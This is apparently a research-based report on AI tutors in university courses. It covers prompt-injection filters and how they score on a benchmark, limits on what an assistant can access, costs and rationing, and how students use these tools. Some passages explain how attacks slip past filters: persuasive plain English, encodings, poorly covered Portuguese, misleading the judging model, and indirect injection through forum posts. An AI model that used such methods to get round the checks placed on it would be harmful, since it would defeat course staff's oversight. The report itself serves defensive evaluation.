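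Attacks in plain English, including all the persuasive approaches that Zhao and colleagues tested, would probably pass the first stage and never reach GPT-4. An encoding that uses only letters and digits might pass too. The character check is also hard to tune for a programming course, because honest students often paste in code full of brackets and semicolons.

The second stage is also vulnerable, because GPT-4 has to read the suspicious text to judge it, and a student could write that text to mislead GPT-4. The guard examines only what students send, so it would not detect the Duck giving away a solution in reply to a harmless question.

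### Filters compared on 480 queries

Maiorano compared several defences on the same 480 synthetic queries: 369 attacks and 111 honest questions. The queries, written in English and Brazilian Portuguese, imitated students' messages to a programming tutor.

Maiorano's own layered filter first compares each message with 30 patterns typical of attacks. It then puts markers around the student's text, checks that the text does not imitate them, and removes control characters. After the model replies, the software checks that the reply has the expected structure. A fourth layer checks for students who keep rephrasing a blocked request, but it played no part in this test because each query was independent.

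Meta's Prompt Guard is a small model that scores each message by how much it resembles an attack. The course blocks messages that score above a threshold it chooses. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that, in this test, used GPT-4.1 to judge each message.

The last two columns of the table show what the results would mean for a course the size of CS50, assuming 20,000 questions a day, of which 200 (1%) are attacks and 19,800 are honest.

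| Defence | Bypass rate | False positive rate | Average delay | Attacks stopped per day | Honest questions blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 ms | 61 | 0 |
| Layered filter | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 ms | 107 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard, default | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 ms | 123 | About 710 |
| Prompt Guard, higher threshold | 40.65% | 0% | About 74 ms | 119 | 0 |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.22% | About 1.5 s | 200 | About 3,200 |
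| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.44% | 0% | About 1.7 s | 195 | 0 |

On its balanced setting, NeMo would stop all 200 attacks but also block about 3,200 honest questions (0.1622 × 19,800). Only about 6% of the messages it blocked would be attacks, compared with 95% in the benchmark, where attacks made up 77% of the queries. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, but a real course has a much higher proportion of honest questions, so even a modest false positive rate affects many students.

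The 1% attack rate is an assumption, and a reasonable one for an ordinary day. At Arizona State, 3.5% of messages asked outright for a solution, which is not in itself an attack. If 5% of questions were attacks, NeMo's balanced setting would still block about 3,100 honest questions to stop 1,000 attacks.

Maiorano favours the layered filter because it blocked no honest questions and added almost no delay, but the benchmark's figures support two of the alternatives more strongly. With a slightly higher threshold, Prompt Guard also blocked no honest questions and let fewer attacks through. NeMo's permissive setting stopped nearly all the attacks and blocked no honest questions either. It takes 1.7 seconds, which Maiorano considers too slow for interactive use, but students may accept that if the tutor's reply takes several seconds anyway. NeMo also costs about $12.50 per 1,000 queries on the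 balanced setting.

These zeros come from only 111 honest questions, so a filter that blocked none of them could still wrongly block up to about 2.7% of honest questions in the long run, or some 530 a day in the example. The favourable settings for Prompt Guard and NeMo also come from a comparison on the test queries themselves, so a course should confirm them on new ones. Maiorano tuned the layered filter's patterns to avoid common phrases in honest questions, which may have helped it avoid false positives here.

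### What the benchmark leaves open

Real students may write differently from the synthetic ones. A frustrated student who has tried everything and demands to know how to fix a bug can sound like an attacker. Such messages are probably more common just before a deadline, when a wrongly blocked question does the most harm. Maiorano did not test the filters on real messages, in other subjects, or over whole conversations.

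The layered filter let through 25.1% of the English attacks but 73.5% of the Portuguese ones, mainly because its patterns covered Portuguese poorly. Any filter that relies on particular wording has this problem. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always rephrase.

An attack that gets past a filter can still fail to get a solution from the tutor. Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that had passed the layered filter to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The cloud provider's safety filter rejected 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. The software that checked the replies found no leaked solution, though it could have missed a subtle hint.

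This makes the 46.34% bypass rate look much less alarming. The course may not have needed the layered filter at all, since the tutor's instructions and the provider's filter might have stopped the other 198 attacks too. Maiorano did not report results for those attacks without the layered filter. A university could easily test this by sending the same attacks to its assistant with the filter on and off, and counting the solutions it returns each time.

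The benchmark left out indirect injection. Maiorano argues that tutors mostly read what students type and retrieve passages from trusted textbooks and problem sets. This holds for the Duck's lecture captions, which only staff can change, but not for an assistant that searches forum posts or reads uploaded files, which anyone in the class may have written.

### Limiting what an attack can reach

Since every filter lets something through, a course should also decide what the assistant can read and do. The assistant cannot reveal files it never receives, so staff can leave answer keys, upcoming exam questions and hidden test cases out of its prompt and searchable documents. Zhao and colleagues gave their tutors the solutions to improve their hints. A course could do this for practice problems and avoid it for graded work.

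Withholding material from the assistant protects homework less well than exams. Arizona State's tutor had no copy of the solutions but still provided some, because a capable model can solve many beginners' exercises itself. It cannot work out next week's exam questions or a classmate's grade in the same way.

PeteChat's developers fine-tuned their model on course materials that included earlier exams and their solutions. Software can block a student's access to a document, but material is hard to remove from a model that has been trained on it. A course that plans to reuse old exam questions should therefore leave them out of the training data.

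Permissions need similar limits. David C recommends that an LLM processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person. An assistant answering a student could look up that student's deadlines but not the class list. If it also reads a forum post by another student, it should have no power to act for either of them. The LMS has to enforce these limits in ordinary software, since a student's message may override a rule in the model's prompt.

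Pisan's tutor applied the same idea to solutions. Ordinary software limited how much help the tutor could give, and nothing a student typed could raise that limit. For grades, the equivalent is to have a member of staff approve each mark. Instructors in the Qatar course reviewed every score before students saw it, which is practical for 24 students but would take far longer for the 1,028 in Taiwan.

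Removing personal data limits the damage if other protections fail. CS50.ai does this before it calls GPT-4, so the model's provider never receives the removed details. Automatic removal will probably miss some details, because a student may describe an illness or a family problem without giving a name. A course can reduce this risk by telling students what not to type.

Purdue ran PeteChat on the university's own computers, using a model from Meta's Llama-3 family, so students' messages never reached an outside AI company. But in the grading tests by Li and colleagues at Michigan State, the open models small enough to run locally were generally easier to manipulate than the commercial ones. A university that hosts its own model should therefore be especially strict about what that model can access.

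Logs help staff find the attacks that succeed. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output and every attempt to use a tool, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can give an early warning. Staff can't rely on the model to report an attack. In the trials by Wanjura and colleagues, the stronger models mentioned the hidden instruction only 1.4% of the time, even though they usually ignored it. A second model can search the logs instead, as in Taiwan, with a person reviewing whatever it flags before anyone accuses a student. The logs also contain students' questions and mistakes, so the course has to restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

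## What does an assistant cost, and how do courses ration it?

In 2023 a question to CS50's Duck cost about five cents. At late-2026 prices, a similar question costs about a tenth of a cent on a small model, but can cost more than ten cents on a top model that reasons at length before answering. The bill also depends on how long conversations run, how many model calls the software makes for each question, and whether there is a limit on how many questions each student can ask.

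### Why long conversations cost more

Providers charge one price for input, the text the model reads, and usually a higher one for output, the text it writes. Each turn of a conversation costs:

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

OpenAI publishes the same formula with one more term, for input that it has recently processed and charges at a discount.

Input grows during a conversation because the application resends all earlier messages with each new question. Suppose the system prompt has 1,000 tokens, each question 100 and each reply 300. GPT-4 costs $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. The first question uses 1,100 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and costs 5.1 cents. By the tenth, the nine earlier exchanges have raised the input to 4,700 tokens and the cost to 15.9 cents. The whole conversation costs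 $1.05, while asking the ten questions in separate chats would cost 51 cents.

For a conversation of *n* questions, with a system prompt of *s* tokens, questions of *q* and replies of *r*, the total input is:

*n*(*s* + *q*) + (*q* + *r*) × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second part grows with the square of *n*. Twenty questions in one chat would cost $3.30, more than three times as much as ten. Trinity's assistant avoids this growth by resending only the last ten exchanges. In this example, that would cap each question's input at 5,100 tokens and its cost at about 17 cents, but the model would no longer receive older exchanges.

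Retrieved passages can cost more than the conversation. KAIST's assistant added five passages of up to 2,048 tokens to each question. At GPT-4's price, the maximum of 10,240 tokens would cost 31 cents, six times as much as the first question in the example. On GPT-4o mini, which KAIST used, they cost about 0.15 cents. CS50's 30-second lecture captions are perhaps 100 tokens each, so five of them would add 1.5 cents on GPT-4. The application should also drop old passages from the history, because a ten-question chat that keeps them sends 55 sets of passages instead of ten.

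### What courses have paid

Liu and colleagues at Harvard reported costs of $0.05 per prompt and $1.90 per student per month in November 2023. By mid-November 2024, they were reporting an average of $1.50 per student per year. Twelve months at $1.90 would cost $22.80, so the annual cost per student appears to have fallen by 93%.

The cost per query fell much less, by about a third at most. By then 211,000 students had sent the Duck 10 million queries, or about 47 each. A query cost about 3.2 cents if each student cost $1.50 in total, or about 4.5 cents if each cost $1.50 a year over the 17 months since launch.

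Most of the apparent saving probably came from averaging over more people who sent few prompts. At five cents a prompt, the 2023 figure of $1.90 per person per month pays for 38 prompts, nearly as many as the later average student sent in total. The 2023 figure also seems to cover only people who were active that month. CS50.ai was receiving 15,000 to 20,000 prompts a day, which would cost $22,500 to $30,000 a month. At $1.90 each, that is 12,000 to 16,000 people, but more than 50,000 had used it by then.

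The switch to GPT-4o made new questions cheaper. The first version of GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the 5.1-cent question in the example would have cost about one cent. But two-thirds of the Duck's messages by late 2024 dated from the GPT-4 period, which kept the average cost high. A campus course can estimate its budget by multiplying its expected number of questions by current prices. The figure of $1.50 a year would be misleading for a class that uses its assistant every week.

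Auckland paid more per question for the same model. Denny and colleagues spent US$510 on 13 days of GPT-4 in October 2023, when 813 students sent 6,051 queries to CodeHelp. That is 8.4 cents a query and 63 cents a student. CodeHelp makes several model calls for each question, partly to check that the reply contains no code, which probably explains the higher price. Resending earlier messages is an unlikely cause, since CodeHelp was designed without follow-up questions.

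Lubin (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Support Individualized Learning*, tested a modified CodeHelp with GPT-4o for a cybersecurity course at Georgia Tech. No students used it live. Over three days, the average input rose from 1,047 to 4,714 tokens per request as the test prompts included more code. The average output rose only from 350 to 439 tokens. Lubin concluded that input drove the cost.

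The thesis reports costs of 0.03 to 0.33 cents per request, but these do not match its token counts. The third day's reported bill of $0.3189 is exactly what the second day's tokens would have cost at GPT-4o's list prices, so the costs and token counts may be offset by a day. At those prices, the token counts work out to 0.6 cents per request on the first day and 1.6 cents on the third. Longer input accounts for about nine-tenths of that increase, which supports Lubin's conclusion even though the published costs look too low.

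The most detailed recent figures come from Old Dominion University in Virginia. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a tutor that calls Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash four times for each question. Three of the calls separately cover the lecture video, the student's code and how to guide the student, and the fourth merges their answers. Together, the calls use an average of 6,671 input tokens and 767 output tokens per question, which cost 0.39 cents at the standard rate. If a student asked 15 questions on each of 45 class days, the tutor would cost $2.63 for the semester.

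Keeping answers fast when many students use an assistant at once costs extra. The researchers had up to 50 simulated users at a time replay about 100 questions from a graduate seminar. At the standard rate, the median wait rose from 4.1 seconds for one user to 9.3 seconds for 40. Google's priority service kept the median at four seconds or less, for 1.8 times the price, or $4.79 per student per semester. That may be worth paying for a course whose students all ask for help in the same lab session.

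A university can also reserve capacity for a fixed fee, which was $18,900 a month in this test. The priority service charges 0.71 cents per question, so the university would need about 2.7 million questions a month to break even. CS50, at 20,000 questions a day, would have only 600,000 a month. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides suggest reserving capacity only for class hours, but the prices they quote are for commitments of a month or longer.

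Tokens can be a tiny part of an assistant's cost. O'Regan and Kokaram spent about €841 running Trinity's assistant for 49 days, and only €6.23 went on tokens. Almost all the rest paid for a virtual machine, a search service, a database and other cloud services that cost the same however many questions students ask. The total came to about 45 cents for each of the 1,889 queries. The team later found the virtual machine was larger than necessary and thought better-sized services could cut costs by at least 40%. Other courses could also share the services.

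Trinity's total leaves out staff time. Each update of the course material took about an hour, and the team made two to four a week for seven weeks. At an assumed €30 an hour, those 14 to 28 hours would cost €420 to €840, and the upper figure is about as much as the cloud services cost. Supervision costs even more. For the British school trial where tutors approved every message, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* put the token cost of a session at about half a cent and an online tutor's average rate at £35.29 an hour, so one minute of a tutor's time costs at least 100 times as much as the tokens for a session.

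| Source | Model and date | What the figure covers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Harvard | GPT-4, November 2023 | Not itemised | 5 cents |
| Liu and colleagues, Harvard | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to November 2024 | Not itemised | 3 to 5 cents, calculated from totals |
| Denny and colleagues, Auckland | GPT-4, October 2023 | Whole study | 8.4 cents |
| Lubin, Georgia Tech | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Tokens, in tests | 0.6 to 1.6 cents, calculated from tokens |
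| O'Regan and Kokaram, Trinity | GPT-4o mini, spring 2025 | Tokens and cloud services | €0.45, including €0.003 for tokens |
| Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, Old Dominion | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2026 | Tokens for four calls | 0.39 or 0.71 cents |

### Cheaper tokens, dearer reasoning

The next table shows the cost of the same ten-question chat on older and newer models. It uses OpenAI's prices from September 2026 and Google's from October, with Google Cloud's December price for Gemini 4 Argon. The last column adds 2,000 thinking tokens per question, for the text a reasoning model generates before it answers. Google charges for these tokens as output, and the column assumes that OpenAI does too.

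| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Ten-question chat | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30.00 | $60.00 | $1.05 | – |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $0.10 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.006 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.009 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 31 December 2026 | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.03 | $0.11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.18 | $0.58 |
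| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.44 | $1.44 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $30.00 | $180.00 | $1.41 | $5.01 |

A small current model costs about a hundredth of what GPT-4 did. But a course that always uses one of the strongest models, with reasoning turned on, can pay more per chat than CS50 would have paid in 2023. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), an hour of AI tutoring cost between $0.067 and $21.24, depending on the model.

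Thinking tokens can make up most of the cost of using an LLM. *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at Delft University of Technology in which 226 students wrote instructions for an LLM that steered a robot through a grid. A quarter of the 494 prompts went to a small model without reasoning and the rest to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. The prompts cost $23.19 in total, including $22.21 for thinking tokens. Students typically waited about 40 seconds for a response with reasoning, compared with a few seconds without it.

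The extra money did buy better answers. Given only a description of the easiest task, the small model consistently broke the rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro often solved it perfectly. Clearer instructions also helped, and on the hardest task they lowered the cost too. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro from which side to approach two of the checkpoints cut its average use from 13,471 tokens to 6,914 and raised its average score from 355 to 650 out of 1,000. However, the team ran each version only ten times, and scores varied widely.

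Prices can also change during an academic year. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, as the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026) records. Prices also rise when Google's introductory discounts end. Gemini 4 Argon doubled in price on 1 December 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, shortly before many spring terms begin. Google has a free tier, but the company uses what people type there to improve its products, so a university with Trinity's privacy requirements could not use it.

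A university with its own hardware can avoid these changes. Barghorn and colleagues ran EPFL's small model on a university cluster that charges $0.37 per hour for a graphics processor. They calculated that this cost $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens, and described their system as about 56 times cheaper than GPT-5. That ratio holds if input and output are equal. With Old Dominion's mix of nearly nine input tokens per output token, it would be about 36. With the same mix, the ratio against GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model in the comparison, would be only about 1.4, and the saving might not cover the staff time needed to run a model locally.

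### How CS50's hearts work

The Duck's hearts limit how fast each student can ask questions, which is called throttling. The rules fit in three lines:

1. A student starts with ten hearts.
2. Each question uses one heart, and a student with none has to wait.
3. One heart returns every three minutes.

If the row never holds more than ten hearts, a student can ask at most 10 + *t*/3 questions in *t* minutes, rounded down. That is 30 in the first hour and 20 in every hour after that. A student who asks one question every three minutes never runs out of hearts. They last about an hour at one question every two minutes, and about a quarter of an hour at one a minute.

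The limit allows about 480 questions a day, which would cost $24 at five cents each. A student who asked that many every day for a month would cost $720, compared with the reported average of $1.90. Few people could do so by hand, so the daily limit mainly stops automated scripts. A typical user, who sent 15 prompts a day in late 2023, would notice the hearts only when asking many questions in quick succession, perhaps while fixing a program the night before a deadline.

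Each question uses one heart, whether it is a short first question or one sent with a long conversation and a pasted program. On GPT-4, a prompt of 8,000 tokens would cost at least 24 cents, so 480 of them would cost more than $115. CS50 could limit its spending more exactly by deducting hearts by the number of tokens, but students would find it harder to predict how many hearts a question would use.

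### Do limits help students learn?

Besides cost, Liu and colleagues gave two teaching reasons for the hearts. A student with few questions left may think harder about what to ask, and asking precise questions is a skill worth learning. Waiting for a heart also forces a break, after which the student may see the problem afresh.

In their feedback, some students asked for less throttling because they preferred to chat with the Duck without restrictions. The team replied that it would keep adjusting the limit but did not plan to remove it soon.

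Both teaching reasons are plausible, but the Harvard team did not test them by comparing students under different limits. Daily prompts per user rose from 5 to 15 during 2023 with the hearts in place, so the limit did not stop use from growing, but this does not show whether students learned more from the questions they asked. The Delft tests show that a more specific prompt can get a better answer with fewer tokens. They did not limit the number of prompts, however, so they do not show that a limit makes people write better ones.

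The hearts may also work against good tutoring. When the Duck asks a leading question, the student has to use another heart to answer it, while a complete solution takes only one. A student who is short of hearts therefore has a reason to prefer the solution. Students can also save hearts by putting several problems into one message, but the message is then longer and the answer may be less focused.

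Another risk is that a student who runs out of queries will turn to ChatGPT. The Duck's logs cannot show this, because they contain the same three-minute gap whether the student waits or uses ChatGPT.

A course could test all of this by randomly giving some students ten hearts and others fifty, then comparing their results on an exam taken without AI. An anonymous survey could ask both groups which other chatbots they had used. The course would also need to look separately at students who ran out of hearts, since a limit that most students never reach can hardly affect the average.

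At Trinity, where O'Regan and Kokaram allowed the assistant in one open-book exam, students who worried about unfairness or overreliance themselves proposed limiting prompts per student, deducting marks for each query or giving bonus points for not using it. Deducting marks would also save money, but it would penalise the students who most need help.

### Other ways to control spending

A daily quota sets a lower maximum daily cost per student than hearts do. At five cents a question, a quota of thirty questions, twice what the average CS50 user asks in a day, would cost at most $1.50, compared with $24 under hearts. But a student who uses the thirtieth question at 8 p.m. gets no help until the next day, while one who runs out of hearts waits three minutes.

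Lubin suggests a more flexible version, with a token budget for each week or assignment. Unused tokens could carry over to the next assignment, a dashboard would show students what they had left, and the instructor would keep a reserve for those who needed more. Counting tokens reflects the actual cost better than counting questions. But it could be hard on beginners, who often paste in a whole program when they can't tell which lines matter.

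A course can limit each student's use only if the software can tell students apart. Students used Trinity's assistant anonymously, so they could ask what they called dumb questions without embarrassment. A course that wants both limits and anonymity could give each student a random code, which lets the software count questions without storing names.

A budget for the whole course protects the university from an unexpected bill, but if spending stops at the limit, everyone loses the assistant at once. This would most likely happen just before a deadline, when use is highest. Staff can avoid this by setting an alert well below the limit and switching to a cheaper model when the alert goes off.

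Sending easy questions to a cheap model saves money all the time. If GPT-5.6 Luna answered 80% of questions and GPT-6 Astra the rest, ten questions would cost about 10 cents instead of 44, before the cost of deciding which model to use. That decision is hard because a question like "Why doesn't this work?" looks simple but may involve a difficult bug. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides similarly propose letting their four-call tutor skip the calls that a simple question doesn't need, but they have not yet tested this.

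Caching reduces the cost of resending text. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt for a while and charges less if the next prompt starts the same way. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $1 per million cached tokens instead of $10, plus a small premium for storing them the first time. In the ten-question example, this would cut the cost from 44 cents to about 23. With thinking tokens included, the saving would be only about 14%, because they count as output, which caching doesn't discount.

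The caching discount covers only text that is identical from the start of the prompt. Some assistants, such as KAIST's and Trinity's, put the current time in the prompt. If the time comes first, every prompt begins differently and the cache is useless, so the time should go near the end, with the retrieved passages.

Shortening the system prompt used to save a lot of money. At GPT-4's price, 1,000 tokens of instructions cost three cents per question. If CS50's prompts were already that long in 2023, halving them would have saved about $300 a day at 20,000 questions. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the same cut would save $2 a day. The saving hardly matters on a small model, but instruction dilution is still a reason to keep prompts short.

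OpenAI and Google both offer batch processing at half price. It is too slow for live chat, but it could suit draft forum answers that an instructor reviews before students see them, or an overnight test of a new prompt on hundreds of saved questions.

Vendor credits lower a university's bill but not the cost of running the assistant. Liu and colleagues noted that companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft often give credits for educational use. Google provided research credits for the Old Dominion tutor. A university that runs a trial on credits should still record what it would have cost at full price, to know whether it can afford to continue when the credits end.

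With a campus licence, a university pays a fixed price per student and the vendor takes the risk of heavy use. Whether this saves money depends on how many students use the assistant. Suppose a hypothetical licence costs $3 per student per month, and a university with 20,000 students expects half of them to use the assistant as much as CS50's 2023 users did. The licence would cost $60,000 a month, while paying by the token, at $1.90 per active student, would cost $19,000. The vendor may also limit use, so a licence does not necessarily end rationing.

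### Running up the bill on purpose

Anyone who can send messages to an assistant can waste the operator's money. Security specialists call this a denial-of-wallet attack. Each call costs money whatever the model replies, so the attacker does not need to defeat any guardrail or obtain a solution. A script that sends long messages and asks for long answers is enough, and a reasoning model increases the cost by adding thinking tokens.

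Suppose a script sends GPT-6 Astra one message every ten seconds, each using 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. Each message costs $1.25, so the script would cost $10,800 a day. CS50's hearts would limit it to 480 messages a day, which would cost $600. If the software also refused messages over 5,000 tokens and stopped replies, including thinking, at 1,000 tokens, the script would cost at most $48 a day. A course therefore needs to limit both the number of messages and their length.

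The checks that protect an assistant can make an attack more expensive for the course. CS50.ai makes a second call to GPT-4 whenever a message contains suspicious characters, so an attacker can trigger two calls with one message. NeMo Guardrails cost about 1.25 cents per message in Maiorano's tests, more than a ten-question chat costs on GPT-5.6 Luna. The software should first check the student's remaining allowance and the length of the message, since neither check needs a model.

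Limits per account also fail if one person can open many accounts. At five cents a question, someone with a hundred accounts of ten hearts each could run up a bill of $2,400 a day. University logins largely prevent this on campus, but a course that anyone online can join needs some other check on new accounts, or a shared limit for all of them.

An attacker who obtains the course's API key, the password its software uses to call the model, can bypass the hearts. Staff should keep the key on the server and set a spending limit with the provider. Lubin recommends separate keys for each student and each feature so that staff can track costs. Separate keys would also make it easier to find the source of a sudden rise in costs and shut off one key without stopping the whole assistant.

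An overall spending limit is still necessary, but an attacker can use it to shut down the assistant for everyone. To prevent this, limits on individual students should take effect long before the course's budget runs out. An account that sends 480 questions in a day is sending 32 times as many as the average CS50 user did in late 2023, so software can easily flag it for staff to check.

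## How do students use the assistants, and what do they think of them?

Few students use an assistant enough to strain its budget. Kweon and colleagues followed the KAIST programming course for 14 weeks in autumn 2024. Of the 472 students who agreed to take part, 237 never used the assistant and another 107 asked it fewer than five questions. Fifty-nine students (12.5%) sent 78% of the 3,869 questions, and one of them sent 375.

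Far fewer students in CS50 never used the assistant. In a survey at the end of autumn 2023, only 3% of respondents said they had never used the course's AI tools. CS50 banned ChatGPT, which gave students a reason to use the Duck. It is also an introductory course, and at KAIST, too, beginners used the assistant most. Students there with no coding experience averaged 62 questions, compared with 4.5 for advanced programmers, although a few very heavy users may account for much of that gap.

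### Late evenings and deadlines

In Colorado, Liu and colleagues logged 12,060 conversations in three computer science courses in spring 2024. Use stayed high from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m., when staff are hard to reach, and almost stopped before dawn. Use was heavier in the introductory course than in the advanced ones. Students of operating systems, the most advanced of the three subjects, made little use of the assistant until exams approached.

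Assessment drove use even more at Trinity. O'Regan and Kokaram counted 1,889 questions in seven weeks, an average of about 39 a day, but 724 came on the day of one exam. They also cite a business course where students asked 26% of their questions in the 24 hours before the final exam.

When students use an assistant depends on the subject. Szabó, Németh and Tátrai (2025), in *Rethinking University Learning*, describe an assistant that more than 2,000 students at 13 Hungarian universities have used since autumn 2023. Anthropology students sent most of their questions in the weeks before an essay was due, while students preparing for statistics spread theirs more evenly over the term.

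Most conversations are short. In Colorado, 86% ended within three rounds, and in 21% the student opened a chat but asked nothing. Students there also ignored about 65% of the assistant's follow-up questions, though those in the introductory course answered nearly half. Such low response rates make it harder for an assistant to teach by asking leading questions.

### What students ask

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* gives the most detailed breakdown of how students use an assistant, based on Arizona State's cybersecurity course in spring 2025. It covers 309 of the 720 enrolled students, and those 309 sent a median of 353 messages each. Two researchers developed the categories by hand using 4,000 messages, and GPT-5.2 then sorted all 142,526 messages into them.

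| What the student wanted | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To check or fix their own work | 34.7% | "is my [jump] table implementation correct" |
| To supply information | 21.8% | Pasted code or terminal output |
| Help with carrying out a step | 17.2% | "how would i send a curl command with a header" |
| To get unstuck | 13.3% | "How should I start this assignment" |
| To understand a concept or the task | 7.8% | "what is exit code -4" |
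| The full solution | 3.5% | "give me full python script please" |
| Something else | 1.7% | "you are useless" |

Students mainly used the tutor to get their own attempts working. They asked for help understanding something in only about one message in 13, although a student can also learn a concept while fixing a bug.

Some students steered the conversation more than others. The researchers divided conversations of four or more messages into two styles, "proactive" and "reactive". In proactive conversations, students tended to start with a specific question or their own attempt. In reactive ones, which made up 51% of these longer conversations, they often started out confused, then pasted in code and errors and waited for the tutor to interpret them. Students asked for the full solution in about 26% of reactive conversations, compared with 12% of proactive ones.

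At KAIST, 40% of students' questions to the assistant were about the course's three programming projects and 35% were about machine learning theory. A year earlier, when students could ask only human staff on a question-and-answer site, theory made up 8% of 144 questions. Kweon and colleagues suggest that students felt freer to ask the assistant conceptual questions because it was always available and did not judge them.

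They also point out that students asked the assistant over 25 times as many questions as they had asked staff. Part of that difference arises because one problem can take several messages in a chat. The 3,869 questions came from 916 conversations, a little over six times the previous year's 144 exchanges with staff. Even so, many of these questions would probably never have reached a human. Before the course began, 58% of students said they had held back a question from an instructor because they felt uncomfortable, did not want to be a burden or feared sounding silly. Those students later used the assistant more than the others did.

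In the Hungarian courses, about a third of anthropology students' questions mentioned an assigned reading, and some students challenged the assistant when it seemed to contradict itself. Students of statistics and network technologies mostly used it to check formulas and definitions.

### Three courses' surveys

Liu and colleagues at Harvard surveyed CS50's roughly 500 campus students twice in autumn 2023. Neither survey was anonymous. At mid-term, 69% were very or generally confident that the tools' answers were accurate, even though the course had told them to think critically about what they read. The team gives no response rate for that survey.

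When the team wrote up the end-of-term survey, 73% of students had responded. Of these, 88% found the tools always or frequently helpful, 86% loved or liked them, and only 1% disliked them, although some asked for a looser limit on questions. The share of the whole class who found the tools helpful that often would be 64% if none of the remaining students did, and 91% if all of them did. A majority of the class also liked using the tools, whatever the remaining students thought.

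Some of that affection was for the duck, which many students treated as a friendly character (one wrote, "We're friends now"). Liu and colleagues reasonably thought this had contributed to the tools' success, but it also means that a student who "loved" the tools was not necessarily rating the quality of the explanations. At KAIST, by contrast, only 13% of conversations contained a greeting, a thank-you, a joke or anything else sociable.

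KAIST surveyed students before, during and after the 14 weeks the assistant was in use. Students had to complete the surveys to pass the course, but the team assured them that their answers would not affect their grades.

| | Before | During | After | Human instructors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 3.96 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.44 | 3.51 | 4.38 |
| Suitable style (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.80 | 3.92 | 4.07 |
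| Comfort compared with a human TA (−1 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |

The "before" column records what students expected. They found the assistant slightly less helpful and somewhat more trustworthy than they had expected. They still trusted human instructors much more, but felt more comfortable asking the assistant questions.

The small drop in helpfulness came from the 107 students who asked fewer than five questions, whose average rating fell from 3.72 to 3.26. Among those who asked five or more, it rose from about 3.57 to 3.76. Kweon and colleagues suggest that longer use helped students appreciate the assistant. It is at least as likely that students who found the assistant helpful kept using it, since a student who gets two poor answers has little reason to ask a third question.

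The averages also seem to leave out the 237 students who never tried the assistant, about half the class. The averages match the combined ratings of the 235 students who did. It would be useful to know why the others didn't use it, because the logs would look the same for a student who didn't need help and one who distrusted AI.

At Trinity, 36 of 43 students (84%) answered a course survey in spring 2025, in return for 1% of their grade. They rated the assistant 4.22 out of 5 for supporting their learning and 4.19 for the helpfulness of its answers. When asked whether they would prefer it to a real tutor, they averaged 2.78 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). O'Regan and Kokaram took this to mean that students saw the assistant as a complement to a human tutor and that their preference depended on the situation. A survey about a German university's chatbot, which inspired the question,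 produced an average of 2.7.

### An exam with the assistant allowed

Trinity's students sat three open-book exams. In the second, they could use the course assistant but no other chatbot, and they sent it 564 questions, 30% of all the questions it received that term. Average scores changed little, from 53.5% in the first exam, before the assistant's launch, to 52.5% in the second with it and 52.3% in the third without it.

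O'Regan and Kokaram conclude that a well-designed exam can stay valid when students have an assistant. The scores are consistent with that, but they don't rule out that the assistant helped. The three exams had different questions, and the lecturers had written the second to be hard to answer with AI alone. If that exam was harder and the assistant's help offset the added difficulty, the averages would look the same.

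In the survey, 89% of students agreed that the assistant had improved their experience of the exam, compared with relying on notes or memory, but they were divided on whether open-book exams should allow it. In their written answers, 14 were against, 12 were in favour and ten gave no clear answer. Some worried that it would weaken the motivation to master the material or reward less conscientious classmates. High use in an exam can also reflect competition as much as enthusiasm. One student used the assistant "mainly so that I'm not disadvantaged by everyone else using it."

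### What the ratings leave out

In the Trinity survey, students rated their agreement with favourable statements, such as that the assistant "enhanced" their exam experience. O'Regan and Kokaram acknowledge that this wording probably inflated the results, and that the grade incentive may have affected who responded. Students' written comments were less favourable than an average rating above 4 suggests. Of the 36 comments, 11 were plainly positive, 14 were positive with reservations, five were neutral and six were negative.

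Students tend to answer politely when a survey carries their names, especially when the people asking also built the tool. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) found in a small survey, mostly of computing and engineering students, that respondents reported using LLMs on graded work much less than they believed their classmates did. They may have overestimated their classmates' use, but a likely explanation is that they underreported their own. Students can also misremember their use. At Arizona State, 16 of the 309 participants said they had never used the tutor, although the logs contained their conversations with it.

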